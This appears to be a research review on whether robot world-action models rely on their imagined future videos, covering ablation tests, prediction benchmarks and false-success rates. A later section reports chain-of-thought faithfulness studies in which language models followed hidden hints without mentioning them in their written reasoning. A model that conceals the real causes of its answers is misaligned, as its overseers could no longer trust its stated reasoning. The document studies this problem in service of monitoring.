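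They found motion heads by examining how each head links a frame to the one before it. From these links they calculated an implied direction of movement for each image patch and compared it with the movement measured by a standard method. They found interaction heads by hiding the place where the robot would next grasp or release something. A head counted as an interaction head if hiding that place disturbed it more than hiding other places, including the previous target and the target after the next one.

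The main test used Zero-WAM, which takes a human demonstration video as its instruction and generates the future video before the commands. Its video network has 720 heads. On six tasks not seen during fine-tuning, the policy succeeded 57.9% of the time. Success fell to 0.9% with 48 motion heads disabled, compared with 47.4% with 48 random heads disabled. It fell to 40.6% with 24 interaction heads disabled, compared with 53.9% with 24 random heads disabled. Each figure comes from 1,800 episodes.

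Without the motion heads, objects in the imagined video left ghostly trails and the robot stalled. In a video-first design, the damaged video could explain the bad commands. But the action network also reads the internal states of these heads, so it may have failed because it lost those states, regardless of the video's quality. The test shows that the commands depend on these heads, but not whether they depend on the finished frames.

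Disabling the top 24 interaction heads raised the error in the commands, and the robot missed its targets. Yet the error in the predicted video was about the same as when random heads were disabled. The commands evidently depended on information that had little effect on the video as a whole, so the robot could miss a grasp even when the video was fairly normal. However, the video error was averaged over the whole frame, which can hide a small error at the fingertips, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to judge the videos.

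Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on four other models and tasks from their training data. They chose a different number of heads for each model and compared the result with that for the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Future at run time | Success with random heads disabled | Success with motion heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Motus | Generated jointly with commands | 85.0% | 75.8% |
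| OpenWAM-α | Generated jointly with commands | 98.2% | 72.4% |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Generated jointly with commands | 96.6% | 37.5% |

Fast-WAM serves as a control because it generates no future frames. Its motion heads have no movement between frames to track, and disabling them has little effect. The three models that do generate future frames lose between 9 and 59 points when theirs are disabled. The models differ in many other ways, and Cosmos 3 Edge passes video and commands through one shared stream, where damage may spread more easily. Even so, we would expect this pattern if models that generate future frames rely on the motion in them to produce commands.

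### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from treating two questions as one. Yuan and colleagues asked whether a developer can build a good policy that never imagines a future, and found that this is possible on familiar tasks. The swaps and disabled heads test whether a policy that does imagine a future depends on it, and it often does on the same kinds of task. In OpenWAM, for example, the decoupled version completed 98.0% of LIBERO tasks with no exchange between video and commands, while OpenWAM-α, which has the exchange, dropped to 72.4% when its motion heads were disabled.

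The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the policy computes its commands without access to the imagined future or with a damaged version of it. For the motion heads, it gives the difference in success rate between disabling them and disabling random heads.

| Intervention | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes or new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Train without access, Yuan and colleagues | −0.9 to +1.2 | Not tested |
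| Train without access, Zhou and colleagues | −0.9 | −14.0 on LIBERO-Plus |
| Train without access, Tang and colleagues | +2.3 and +4.0 | −16.1 and −14.9 |
| Switch off in one model, Zhang and colleagues | −0.8 and +0.8 on average, but +54 on one task | Not tested |
| Mix in noise, Tang and colleagues | Little change | Little change |
| Swap the two slots, Tang and colleagues | −6.1 to −11.1 | −24.2 to −32.4 |
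| Disable motion heads, Zhu and colleagues | −1.3 without a future, −9 to −59 with one | −46 for Zero-WAM |

In the comparisons by Zhou and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, access to the imagined future helped more in changed scenes, and swapping the slots did more harm there. Noise had little effect in either setting. The motion-head figures don't show that familiarity matters, because Zero-WAM's loss on new tasks lies within the range for familiar ones and comes from a different model. In a familiar scene, the camera image and the instruction may be enough to determine the right commands, so the imagined future adds little. In a changed scene, the action network receives images unlike those it learned from. The video network starts from much broader training, so its forecast can supply what the action network lacks.

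GreenWAM's predictions matched the recorded frames less well in randomized scenes, and the evidence in this section suggests that policies rely more on their imagined videos when the scene changes. Policies may therefore rely most on these videos when they are least accurate, which would be a problem for oversight. This inference combines results from different models, because no one has measured both accuracy and reliance in the same policy across the same scenes.

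The type of intervention explains much of the remaining difference between results. Adding noise leaves most of a video's meaning intact, so the robot may still rely on the video even if the noise has little effect. Disabling a head can damage more than the forecast, so a large effect may overstate that reliance. Neither intervention gives the robot a video of a different plan to follow.

### Replacing one plan with another

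The missing experiment would replace one coherent imagined video with another. For the table with two identical cups and the instruction "pick up the cup", the policy would generate one video of the gripper reaching for the left cup and another of it reaching for the right cup. Researchers would then repeat the left-cup run with the same camera image, instruction, joint readings and random noise for the commands, but with the right-cup video. If the policy relies on the content of its video, the arm should reach for the right cup.

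A simple measure of how far the video steers the robot is

$$S = P(\text{right} \mid do(v = v_R), o, l) - P(\text{right} \mid do(v = v_L), o, l)$$

where $v_R$ and $v_L$ are the two videos. $S$ is 1 if the arm always follows the video and 0 if the video makes no difference to its choice. If the arm goes right in 80 of 100 runs with the right-cup video and in 10 of 100 with the left-cup video, $S$ is 0.7. A tester should also count runs in which the arm reaches neither cup, because a policy that breaks down whenever its video conflicts with its other inputs is sensitive to the video without following it. Swapping one left-cup video for another would show how much disruption comes from any replacement.

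In a joint model, the tester has to replace the video at every denoising step, adding the right amount of noise to the substitute each time. Otherwise the network could restore the original plan in the next step. This is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues gave their frozen model recorded futures at matching noise levels, in place of generated ones, to train their correction. Those recordings showed the same task as the original, so they couldn't show whether the commands would send the robot to a different object if the video did.

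No study published by early December 2026 appears to have made this swap in a joint or two-way model and counted where the robot went. The closest work, *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), instead edits the current camera image, placing a moving target where the robot is expected to meet it. The model uses the edited image as its starting point, so its response shows that it relies on the camera image.

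Two other studies instead change the actions and measure the effect on the predictions. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) replaces a policy's compact action codes with codes from other clips, and the error in the predicted future rises in all 240 clips tested. *ChangeWAM* (2026) halves the commanded movement and finds that the predicted video changes only when the network has a path from commands to video. WALA's swap is close to the experiment a viewer needs, which would replace the imagined video with one from another clip and record which cup the arm reaches.

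## Giving the model the actions and checking the video it predicts

Researchers have more often fixed the actions and checked the predicted video than run the missing experiment, which would change the video and check whether the actions change to match. In these tests, a person or planning program chooses a sequence of actions, an action-conditioned model predicts the resulting video, and a robot or simulator executes the same actions for comparison.

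This test measures accuracy. It also partly tests agreement, because a video in which the arm doesn't make the commanded movement will fail the comparison. It can't test whether a policy relies on its video, because the actions are chosen before the model predicts the video. Some of the models tested are also used as policies, so the results are directly relevant to imagined videos. A tester can also supply clumsy or mistaken actions, and a person watching a robot would most want the results of those to be predicted correctly.

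### Planning with predicted video

Robots planned with predicted video well before today's large video generators. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine described the method in *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2017), and Ebert, Finn and colleagues extended it to more tasks, including moving cloth, in *Visual Foresight* (2018). Their robots gathered training data by pushing objects largely at random, so the recordings did not mostly show successful attempts at a task.

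In visual foresight, a user marks a point on an object in the camera image and the place where it should go. The planner samples many short action sequences, and the model predicts a video for each. The planner scores each video by how close the marked point comes to the goal, draws new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats this a few times. The robot executes the first step of the best-scoring sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. The choice of action depends on the predicted videos by design.

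Searching for the best video also tends to find sequences that the model overrates. Suppose sequence $i$ would really succeed with probability $J_i$, and the model's prediction implies a probability $\hat{J}_i = J_i + \epsilon_i$, where the error $\epsilon_i$ averages zero over all the sequences. A sequence can get a high score because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and the top-scoring sequence usually has some of both. If $J_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ are independent and follow bell curves, the expected real value of a sequence with score $\hat{J}_i$ is

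$$\mathbb{E}[J_i \mid \hat{J}_i] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}\,(\hat{J}_i - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average probability of success, $\sigma_J$ is how much the sequences really differ and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the typical size of the errors. If sequences succeed 30% of the time on average and both spreads are 10 points, the best of 100 sequences will score about 65% but succeed only about 48% of the time. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

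Real prediction errors can be worse than this random noise because they may cluster around certain kinds of action. If a model wrongly shows a cup rising whenever the gripper passes close to it, the planner will keep sampling action sequences that bring the gripper close to the cup. Replanning after each step limits the damage, because the next camera image shows the cup still on the table, but the model may repeat the mistake.

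In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023), Tian, Finn and Wu asked whether better-looking predictions give better control. They connected five video models to the same planner and tested them on 310 simulated tasks in 11 categories. The usual image and video scores did not reliably predict which models would help the robot succeed. Like visual foresight, these models predate the large pretrained generators that current systems build on, so their success rates are little evidence of how well current systems perform.

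The survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (September 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks and finds only four that carry a prediction through to an executed action. It describes counterfactual capability, the ability to predict what other actions would have led to, as "nearly unmeasured".

### Expert actions and unusual ones

Most training recordings show a skilled operator completing a task. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WorldEcho to test how world models handle other actions as well. It has 1,750 action sequences across 50 RoboTwin tasks. These are expert demonstrations, expert actions replayed from a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions from a learned policy, and samples from the robot's full range of movement. The simulator executes every sequence, so each one has a correct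 video.

WorldEcho first checks that a generated video is usable, with a visible gripper, an intact arm, smooth motion and adequate image quality. It then uses an inverse dynamics model to recover the gripper's path from both the generated video and the simulator's video, and measures the gap between the two paths. The measure allows for timing differences and converts rotation errors into an equivalent distance. On the simulator's own videos, the recovered positions are off by only about 3 millimetres, though the errors may be larger on generated frames.

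The researchers tested six models trained only on expert demonstrations. With unusual actions, the average path error rose by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, depending on the model, and the share of unusable videos rose by 3.45 to 7.15 percentage points. In some videos the arm or the scene broke up, while in others the arm moved convincingly but did not make the commanded movement. Most videos remained intact, so a viewer would often see no sign of a problem.

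Three of the six models (LingBot-VA, Motus and Cosmos 3) can also generate commands as policies. The table gives each model's average path error over all 1,750 sequences, including the expert ones. Broader training adds simulated examples of the four unusual kinds of action.

| Model | Can also generate commands | Path error, expert training | Path error, broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | No | 1.9 cm | 1.3 cm |
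| DreamDojo | No | 2.1 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Ctrl-World | No | 2.7 cm | 2.1 cm |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 4.7 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Motus | Yes | 5.5 cm | 2.9 cm |
| Cosmos 3 | Yes | 5.7 cm | 4.2 cm |

The three models that can act as policies have the largest errors under both kinds of training, which is a reason not to assume that a policy's video is as precise as a dedicated simulator's. This doesn't show that combining the two jobs causes the errors, because the models also differ in size, earlier training and how they receive the actions. The video may be more accurate when such a policy generates its own commands, which usually resemble its training data.

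Broader training reduced the error for every model, which suggests that a narrow range of training actions is part of the cause. In a separate test on four tasks, Chen and colleagues added the unusual kinds of action to the training data one at a time. The path error fell with each addition, by 35% in total.

Like WISE's consistency score, WorldEcho's path error covers only the robot's motion, not what happens to objects.

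### Arms that move correctly and objects that don't

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark that does score what happens to objects, using real recordings. Its 335 episodes come from two kinds of robot and from human hands, and the tasks are picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer. A typical episode recorded by a human operator lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail. The model receives the first image and the full record of actions, and must generate the rest of the episode without seeing another real image.

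One score, spatial alignment, measures whether the arm and the handled objects stay close to their real positions. Another, physical correctness, measures whether the generated video shows the same outcome as the real attempt. Annotators mark the end of each attempt, an AI model writes statements about the real result, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", and an AI judge checks whether those statements hold in the generated video. Both scores run from 0 to 100. When 119 study participants compared pairs of videos, their preferences matched the benchmark's scores in about 90% of comparisons.

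The table shows results for the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, with a human operator.

| Model | Spatial alignment, first 30 seconds | Physical correctness, first 30 seconds | Physical correctness, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 67.4 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 57.1 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 54.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| DreamDojo | 54.0 | 53.3 | 38.0 |

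When Duan and colleagues scored the arm and the object separately, Cosmos 3's alignment was 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and IRASim's was 78.8 and 29.1. All seven models they tested scored lower on the object, including those tested on human hands. This makes sense because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's motion also depends on contact, friction and weight, which the model has to infer from the image.

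A well-aligned arm is therefore weak evidence that the video shows the right result. In one drawer-pulling example, the arm's motion is close to the real one, with an alignment score of 80.8, but a drawer that the robot had closed stays open in the video, so the physical correctness score is 0. In a fruit-picking example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp. The benchmark's physical correctness score combines false successes like this with every other wrong outcome, so it doesn't measure how often a missed grasp appears as a success.

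These episodes are much longer than the one or two seconds that most imagined videos cover. GE-Sim 2.0's overall score, which also includes image quality around the arm and objects, falls from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over two minutes. A policy that replans from a new camera image every second doesn't accumulate errors this way, so its videos should be more accurate than videos of whole episodes. But a gripper can miss a fruit within a second, before the policy gets a new image.

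Duan and colleagues also recorded 60 episodes in which a learned policy, not a person, controlled the AgiBot robot. The robot's movements included hesitation, jitter and corrections. GE-Sim 2.0 again had the best spatial alignment, at 78.7, but scored 57.0 for physical correctness, against 62.2 for IRASim. The difference in physical correctness is within the margin of error, but GE-Sim 2.0's large lead in following the arm still gave it no clear advantage in predicting what the robot achieved.

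### Grasps that succeed only in the video

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) count false successes in *DreamTrue*. They took 240 attempts by four VLA policies at three simulated RoboTwin tasks. In the simulator, 96 attempts had succeeded and 144 had failed. They gave the recorded actions to two world models, Ctrl-World and their own, DreamTrue. People who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether it showed the task being completed.

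| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Videos of success that were correct | 76% | 88% |
| Average error in predicted success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |

For the last row, the researchers grouped the attempts into 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, with ten attempts each, and compared the share of videos showing success with the real success rate in each group. The two models differ in design and training data, so the drop from 12.92 to 7.08 points can't all be attributed to any one feature of DreamTrue.

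The less often a robot succeeds at a task, the less a viewer could trust a video that shows it succeeding. The policies in this test succeeded 40% of the time. If a policy succeeded only 10% of the time and Ctrl-World made errors at the same rates as before, then in 100 attempts Ctrl-World would correctly show about 9 successes and show about 16 failures as successes. Only about a third of its videos of success would be correct. For DreamTrue, the figure would be just over half.

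Training data that is mostly successes can produce this optimism even if the model learns the data perfectly. Suppose the fingers close a centimetre to one side of a fruit, and this offset is ten times as common in misses as in successful grasps. If 40% of the grasps in the training data were misses, the odds of a miss with this offset are $\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times 10 \approx 6.7$, or a probability of about 87%. If only 5% were misses, the odds are $\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 10 \approx 0.53$, or about 34%. Given the same image and actions, a model that generates outcomes in proportion to these probabilities would show the fruit being lifted in 13% of its videos in the first case and 66% in the second.

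With few examples of failure, the model also has little chance to learn that the sideways offset matters. If the gripper in the recordings lifts something nearly every time it closes, the model can predict most frames well by moving the object along with the gripper, but this fails when the gripper misses the object.

Li and colleagues tried to correct this without collecting new recordings of failures. They altered the end point of recorded movements, had the model generate videos for the altered actions, and rewarded it for videos without visible defects. A second AI model, trained on human annotations, supplied the reward and penalised defects such as an object rising after a missed grasp or floating in the air.

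On 160 altered action sequences, human judges found implausible interactions in 48.12% of the videos before this stage and 6.25% after it. The model was already good at following the commanded motion, and its score for that barely changed. Before this stage, about half of its videos showed the arm moving roughly correctly but something implausible happening to an object.

But nobody had executed the altered actions, so the judges could only assess whether each video was plausible. A video in which the gripper nudges a bottle that stays upright may look fine even if the real bottle would have fallen. Training against visible defects could also remove the signs viewers would use to spot a bad prediction. The comparison with the simulator is somewhat reassuring because DreamTrue showed fewer false successes than Ctrl-World, but it didn't include the version of DreamTrue from before the new stage.

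False successes can also mislead a policy that learns from generated video. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the actions fail to lift a cup and empty it into a bin, but the model's video shows the robot doing both. The researchers also repeated an earlier method that trains a policy partly on attempts generated by a world model. On a task that involved rotating a QR code, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and 14% after two. They blame both videos with distorted arms or missing grippers and videos that don't follow the actions, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

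World models sometimes predict failure. GreenWAM's videos correctly showed nearly all the reviewed failures in familiar scenes, but many of these failures, such as stacking blocks in the wrong order, don't depend on whether the robot's fingers have a firm grip.

### Measuring the response to a changed action

A planner or a viewer who compares two actions needs to know how the outcome will change. Average prediction error doesn't measure this well. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a metric for it. Let $f(s, u)$ be the state that follows when a robot in state $s$ takes action $u$, and let $\delta u$ be a small change in the action. The real effect of the change is

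$$\Delta = f(s, u + \delta u) - f(s, u)$$

and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the effect the model predicts. The action-perturbation metric is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\lVert \hat{\Delta} - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

A score of 0 means the model predicts the effect exactly. A model that ignores the change has $\hat{\Delta} = 0$ and scores 1, and a model that responds in the wrong direction scores more than 1. Any error that is the same for both actions cancels in the subtraction.

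Suppose a robot pushes a cube 10.0 centimetres, and a slightly stronger push would move it 10.5 centimetres. The table shows three hypothetical models.

| | Distance, original push | Distance, stronger push | Average error | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 10.0 cm | 10.5 cm | | |
| Model A | 13.0 cm | 13.5 cm | 3.0 cm | 0 |
| Model B | 10.2 cm | 10.2 cm | 0.25 cm | 1 |
| Model C | 10.2 cm | 9.9 cm | 0.4 cm | 1.6 |

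Model B has the smallest average error but would be useless for choosing between the pushes, and someone using Model C to make the cube go farther would choose the wrong push. Model A has by far the largest error but correctly predicts the difference between the pushes. However, it overstates every distance by 3 centimetres, so it would mislead a planner that needed the cube to stop at exactly 10.5 centimetres. A planner with a precise target needs a model that has low error and whose predictions change correctly when the push changes.

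A model can have low prediction error and still be insensitive to the robot's actions, because testers usually measure error on actions like those in the training data. If every demonstration in a given scene uses nearly the same push, the model can predict the result from the scene alone and never learn how the push affects it. It will do well on new demonstrations of that push and fail when someone tries a different one.

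Gaggar and colleagues tested this on TD-MPC2, a world model that predicts compressed states, not video. They retrained only the part that predicts the next state, on 100,000 steps of data for each version, and kept everything else fixed. One version learned from expert runs, and the other from similar runs with random noise added to the actions. The two had similar prediction errors, but the version trained with noise predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% more accurately when pushing a cube and about 48% more accurately when inserting a peg.

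This is early evidence from two simulated tasks, and the researchers say it is still unclear how closely sensitivity relates to successful planning. The metric also requires the tester to return to exactly the same starting state and try another action, which is practical only in a simulator.

AFFECT, a training method described in *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), avoids that requirement. A robot moves objects around with no set task while the researchers add known random noise $g$ to its actions. Each run happens only once. Across many runs, the noise correlates with features of the resulting video, such as how far an object moved, and AFFECT trains the model to reproduce that correlation in its own videos. If a feature changes by $\beta$ per unit of noise in the real videos and by $\hat{\beta}$ in the generated ones, the penalty is proportional to $(\beta - \hat{\beta})^2$. A model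 that ignores the noise has $\hat{\beta} = 0$, so it is penalized even if every video looks realistic.

AFFECT raised the correlation between policies' success rates in the DreamDojo world model and on a real robot with the DROID hardware from 0.47 to 0.79. The correlation also rose in the five other combinations of model and robot that the researchers tested. When a planner used the models to choose actions, task success improved by up to 8.3%. These results suggest that training on deliberate variation helps models predict the consequences of actions. But a model can have a high correlation and still overestimate success, because adding 20 percentage points to every policy's real success rate would give a correlation of 1.

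Videos of different actions can also contradict each other. *OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) describes a model that predicts two pushes of the same cube, where one result would require a high-friction table and the other a low-friction one. Each video looks reasonable alone, but a planner that compares them would be comparing pushes on tables with different friction.

### Ranking candidate actions by their imagined futures

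The most favourable evidence comes from *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Best-of-N methods, such as WISE, choose among several candidate chunks by their imagined futures. To measure how much this could help, the researchers saved the exact state of a simulator, executed each candidate from that state, and let the policy continue to the end of the task. They did this more than 100,000 times, with four world action models.

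They first found that the usual estimate of the possible benefit is much too high. Picking whichever of 16 candidates from Cosmos Policy turned out best raised success on three kitchen tasks from 46.1% to 58.3%. But much of this gain came from luck in what happened after the chunk. When the researchers chose candidates by their results in three continuations and tested them in a fourth, only about 9% of the gain remained. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, caused here by lucky outcomes instead of prediction errors.

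The candidates also barely differed, with gripper positions typically 0.15 to 0.35 centimetres apart after 16 steps. This may help explain the small gains from choosing among a policy's own samples, including WISE's on LIBERO. Shifting the proposed movement by about 2, 5 or 10 centimetres in different directions produced more varied candidates, the best of which beat the original by up to 16 points.

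Gao and colleagues then asked whether imagined futures contain information about which shifted candidate will succeed. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a candidate's success from the network's internal numbers. One probe used the numbers that Cosmos Policy computes for the imagined future, and another used those it computes from images of the real future, recorded after the robot executed the candidate. Averaged over eleven test conditions on RoboCasa, the correlation between the probe's ranking and the real results was 0.19 when the probe used imagined futures and 0.15 when it used real ones.

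The probe ranked candidates about as well from imagined futures as from real ones. On LIBERO-Plus, a test planned before the data were collected also found no detectable loss from using imagined futures instead of real ones, either for Cosmos Policy or for a second model, Streaming-WAM. The probe did not rely only on the proposed action, because the imagined future still carried some information about success (a correlation of 0.11) after the researchers removed everything that the network's representation of the action could explain.

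But 0.19 and 0.15 are both weak correlations. If the rankings follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 means the probe puts the better of two candidates first about 56% of the time, and 0.15 means about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied by task, and the correlation reached 0.54 for turning on a microwave. Because the probe can extract so little from the real future, an imagined video could get many details wrong and still do as well as the real one.

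This helps reconcile the result with WorldOracle's poor scores for objects. Cosmos Policy was predicting a short way ahead from a real image, not generating two minutes of video. Also, to rank the candidates, the model only needs to get the differences between them roughly right. If it draws the cup slightly too far to the left in all seven futures, the error hardly affects their order.

This study used a probe that was trained on the results of many executed candidates and had access to the network's internal states, whereas a person would see only the decoded picture. Cosmos Policy's own value estimate, which the researchers had retrained on 1,200 of the policy's runs, had a correlation of only 0.01 with the results. The network contained the information, but a component trained to judge how well a task was going couldn't use it to choose between similar actions.

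Gao and colleagues built a selector that keeps the policy's chunk unless a second probe predicts failure, in which case it ranks twelve shifted versions of the chunk. The selector raised Cosmos Policy's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 76.9% to 81.6% on the tasks used to train the selector and from 62.6% to 69.8% on other tasks. However, a ranker that received only the current state and the direction of the shift gained 1.9 points per decision on the training tasks, compared with 2.5 for the full version. Most of the benefit on those tasks therefore came from learning which direction to shift the chunk in each situation, which required no imagined future.

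## What research on written reasoning suggests

Nobody seems to have tried the swap with imagined video, but there is a closely related test for robots that write out their reasoning. Text is easy to edit, so researchers have been testing whether models rely on their written reasoning since at least 2023. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning.

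### Cutting, corrupting and planting

In the truncation test, a tester cuts the reasoning off partway and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same as with the full text, the missing part made no difference. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports results from this test for a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

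The model could answer 82% to 96% of those science questions without writing anything, but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the text more for algebra. But greater reliance on the reasoning didn't always go with better results. The model relied on its reasoning second most, after algebra, on a set of logic questions, where the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point.

The inserted-error test changes one step of the written reasoning and lets the model continue from there. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6% and chose a wrong option. When they replaced the whole text with dots, the model was no more accurate than when it answered directly. Rewording the text made little difference, so the wording didn't seem to carry hidden information.

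In a hint test, researchers put a cue in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it when the cue changes the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often gave wrong answers because they followed this pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the explanations never mentioned the position of the options.

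Truncating the written reasoning or inserting errors into it tests whether the answer relies on it. The hint test measures completeness, meaning whether the text mentions a cause that the tester knows affected the answer.

### Hint tests since 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length acknowledged hints in their reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the answers, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

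Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with easy and hard hints. An easy hint stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. Every model followed easy hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would explain, by 3 percentage points for two models and 38 for GPT-5.5. A hard hint required a calculation, such as adding the alphabet positions of X and D and taking the remainder after dividing by four. With hard hints, this rate fell nearly to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many hard hints, but almost always wrote out the calculation.

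This supports an argument that reasoning is easier to monitor when the model needs to write it down to reach the answer. That need can't be the whole explanation, because models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded the hint silently.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that text can leave out a hint and still describe part of the real reasoning. They tested three small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. When they replaced the failing explanations with dots, the answer often changed (in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint), so the text had influenced those answers without mentioning the hint.

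They also generated many explanations for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, at least one of 16 explanations from one model mentioned it for nearly 90% of questions. But if each explanation has a 15% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is $1 - 0.85^{16} \approx 93\%$, while a person who reads only one explanation would miss the hint 85% of the time. When hints were in metadata or visual markers, generating more explanations hardly helped.

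### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into a model's written reasoning to test when the text affects the answer. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively, so the text mattered more where the model was less accurate.

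The comparison is uneven because the mathematics errors were wrong numbers and the other errors were misleading statements. To correct for this, Jia and Mu also inserted wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of these errors led to wrong answers. Misleading statements in the school mathematics problems led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time.

A correct answer after an inserted error is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or may have read the error and corrected it. When an AI judge sorted these cases, the share it classed as ignoring the text ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of its instructions. A video test would have the same ambiguity, because a joint model might repair an altered frame in its next denoising step.

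The difference between easy and hard reasoning problems resembles the results for imagined futures, which helped policies little in familiar scenes and much more in changed ones. In both cases, the intermediate output seems to matter most when the model can't get the right answer from the input alone. The resemblance is suggestive, but the kinds of difficulty differ. A changed scene is hard because it looks unfamiliar, while a hard reasoning problem usually needs more steps.

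### Rewriting a robot's reasoning

Robots that reason in words allow a more direct comparison. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short text before each chunk of ten actions. For the instruction "turn on the stove", the text describes the stove and its knob and ends with the next movement. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "stove" to "cream cheese box". They ran 600 simulated episodes per condition across the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal.

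| Instruction | Reasoning used for the actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and starting positions but different reasoning. Substituting correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8). All ten tasks improved, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. The policy must have used the content of its reasoning to recover the original goal, because nothing else in the input named it.

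Success was still 38.0 points below the clean runs, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The strict definition of mechanistic faithfulness requires the instruction to have no effect once the reasoning is fixed. The wrong instruction probably had a direct effect, but some of the gap could come from the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or from the way the researchers inserted the reasoning. They didn't measure these effects separately.

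The researchers scored only the original task, so they didn't count how often the robot pursued the wrong object. They did inspect five episodes in which only the reasoning was wrong. In the two failures, the reasoning mentioned cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot acted on it. In the three successes, the reasoning mentioned objects that weren't in the scene. Five episodes can't establish a pattern, but a test that swaps videos should use two objects within the robot's reach.

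The measured effect of wrong reasoning also depends on the scene. In an earlier run across all four LIBERO suites, wrong reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. LIBERO-Goal uses one scene for ten different goals, so the policy can't identify its goal from the camera image alone. Similarly, swapping the video in a scene with only one sensible action could make a policy look less reliant on its video than it is.

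Other policies depend on their written reasoning to different degrees. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA that paired its reasoning with instructions for a different task. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instructions.

In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the truncation test to a robot arm. They made the policy act after $i$ steps of reasoning and measured how far that action was from the one it chose after the full text, $\lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$. With no reasoning, the action changed relatively little, perhaps because the researchers had started from a policy trained to act without any. A faster version, which acts on older reasoning while still generating new text, generally depended less on its reasoning than the original but succeeded more often on LIBERO, at 77.5% compared with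 70.3%.

### Driving plans that contradict their explanations

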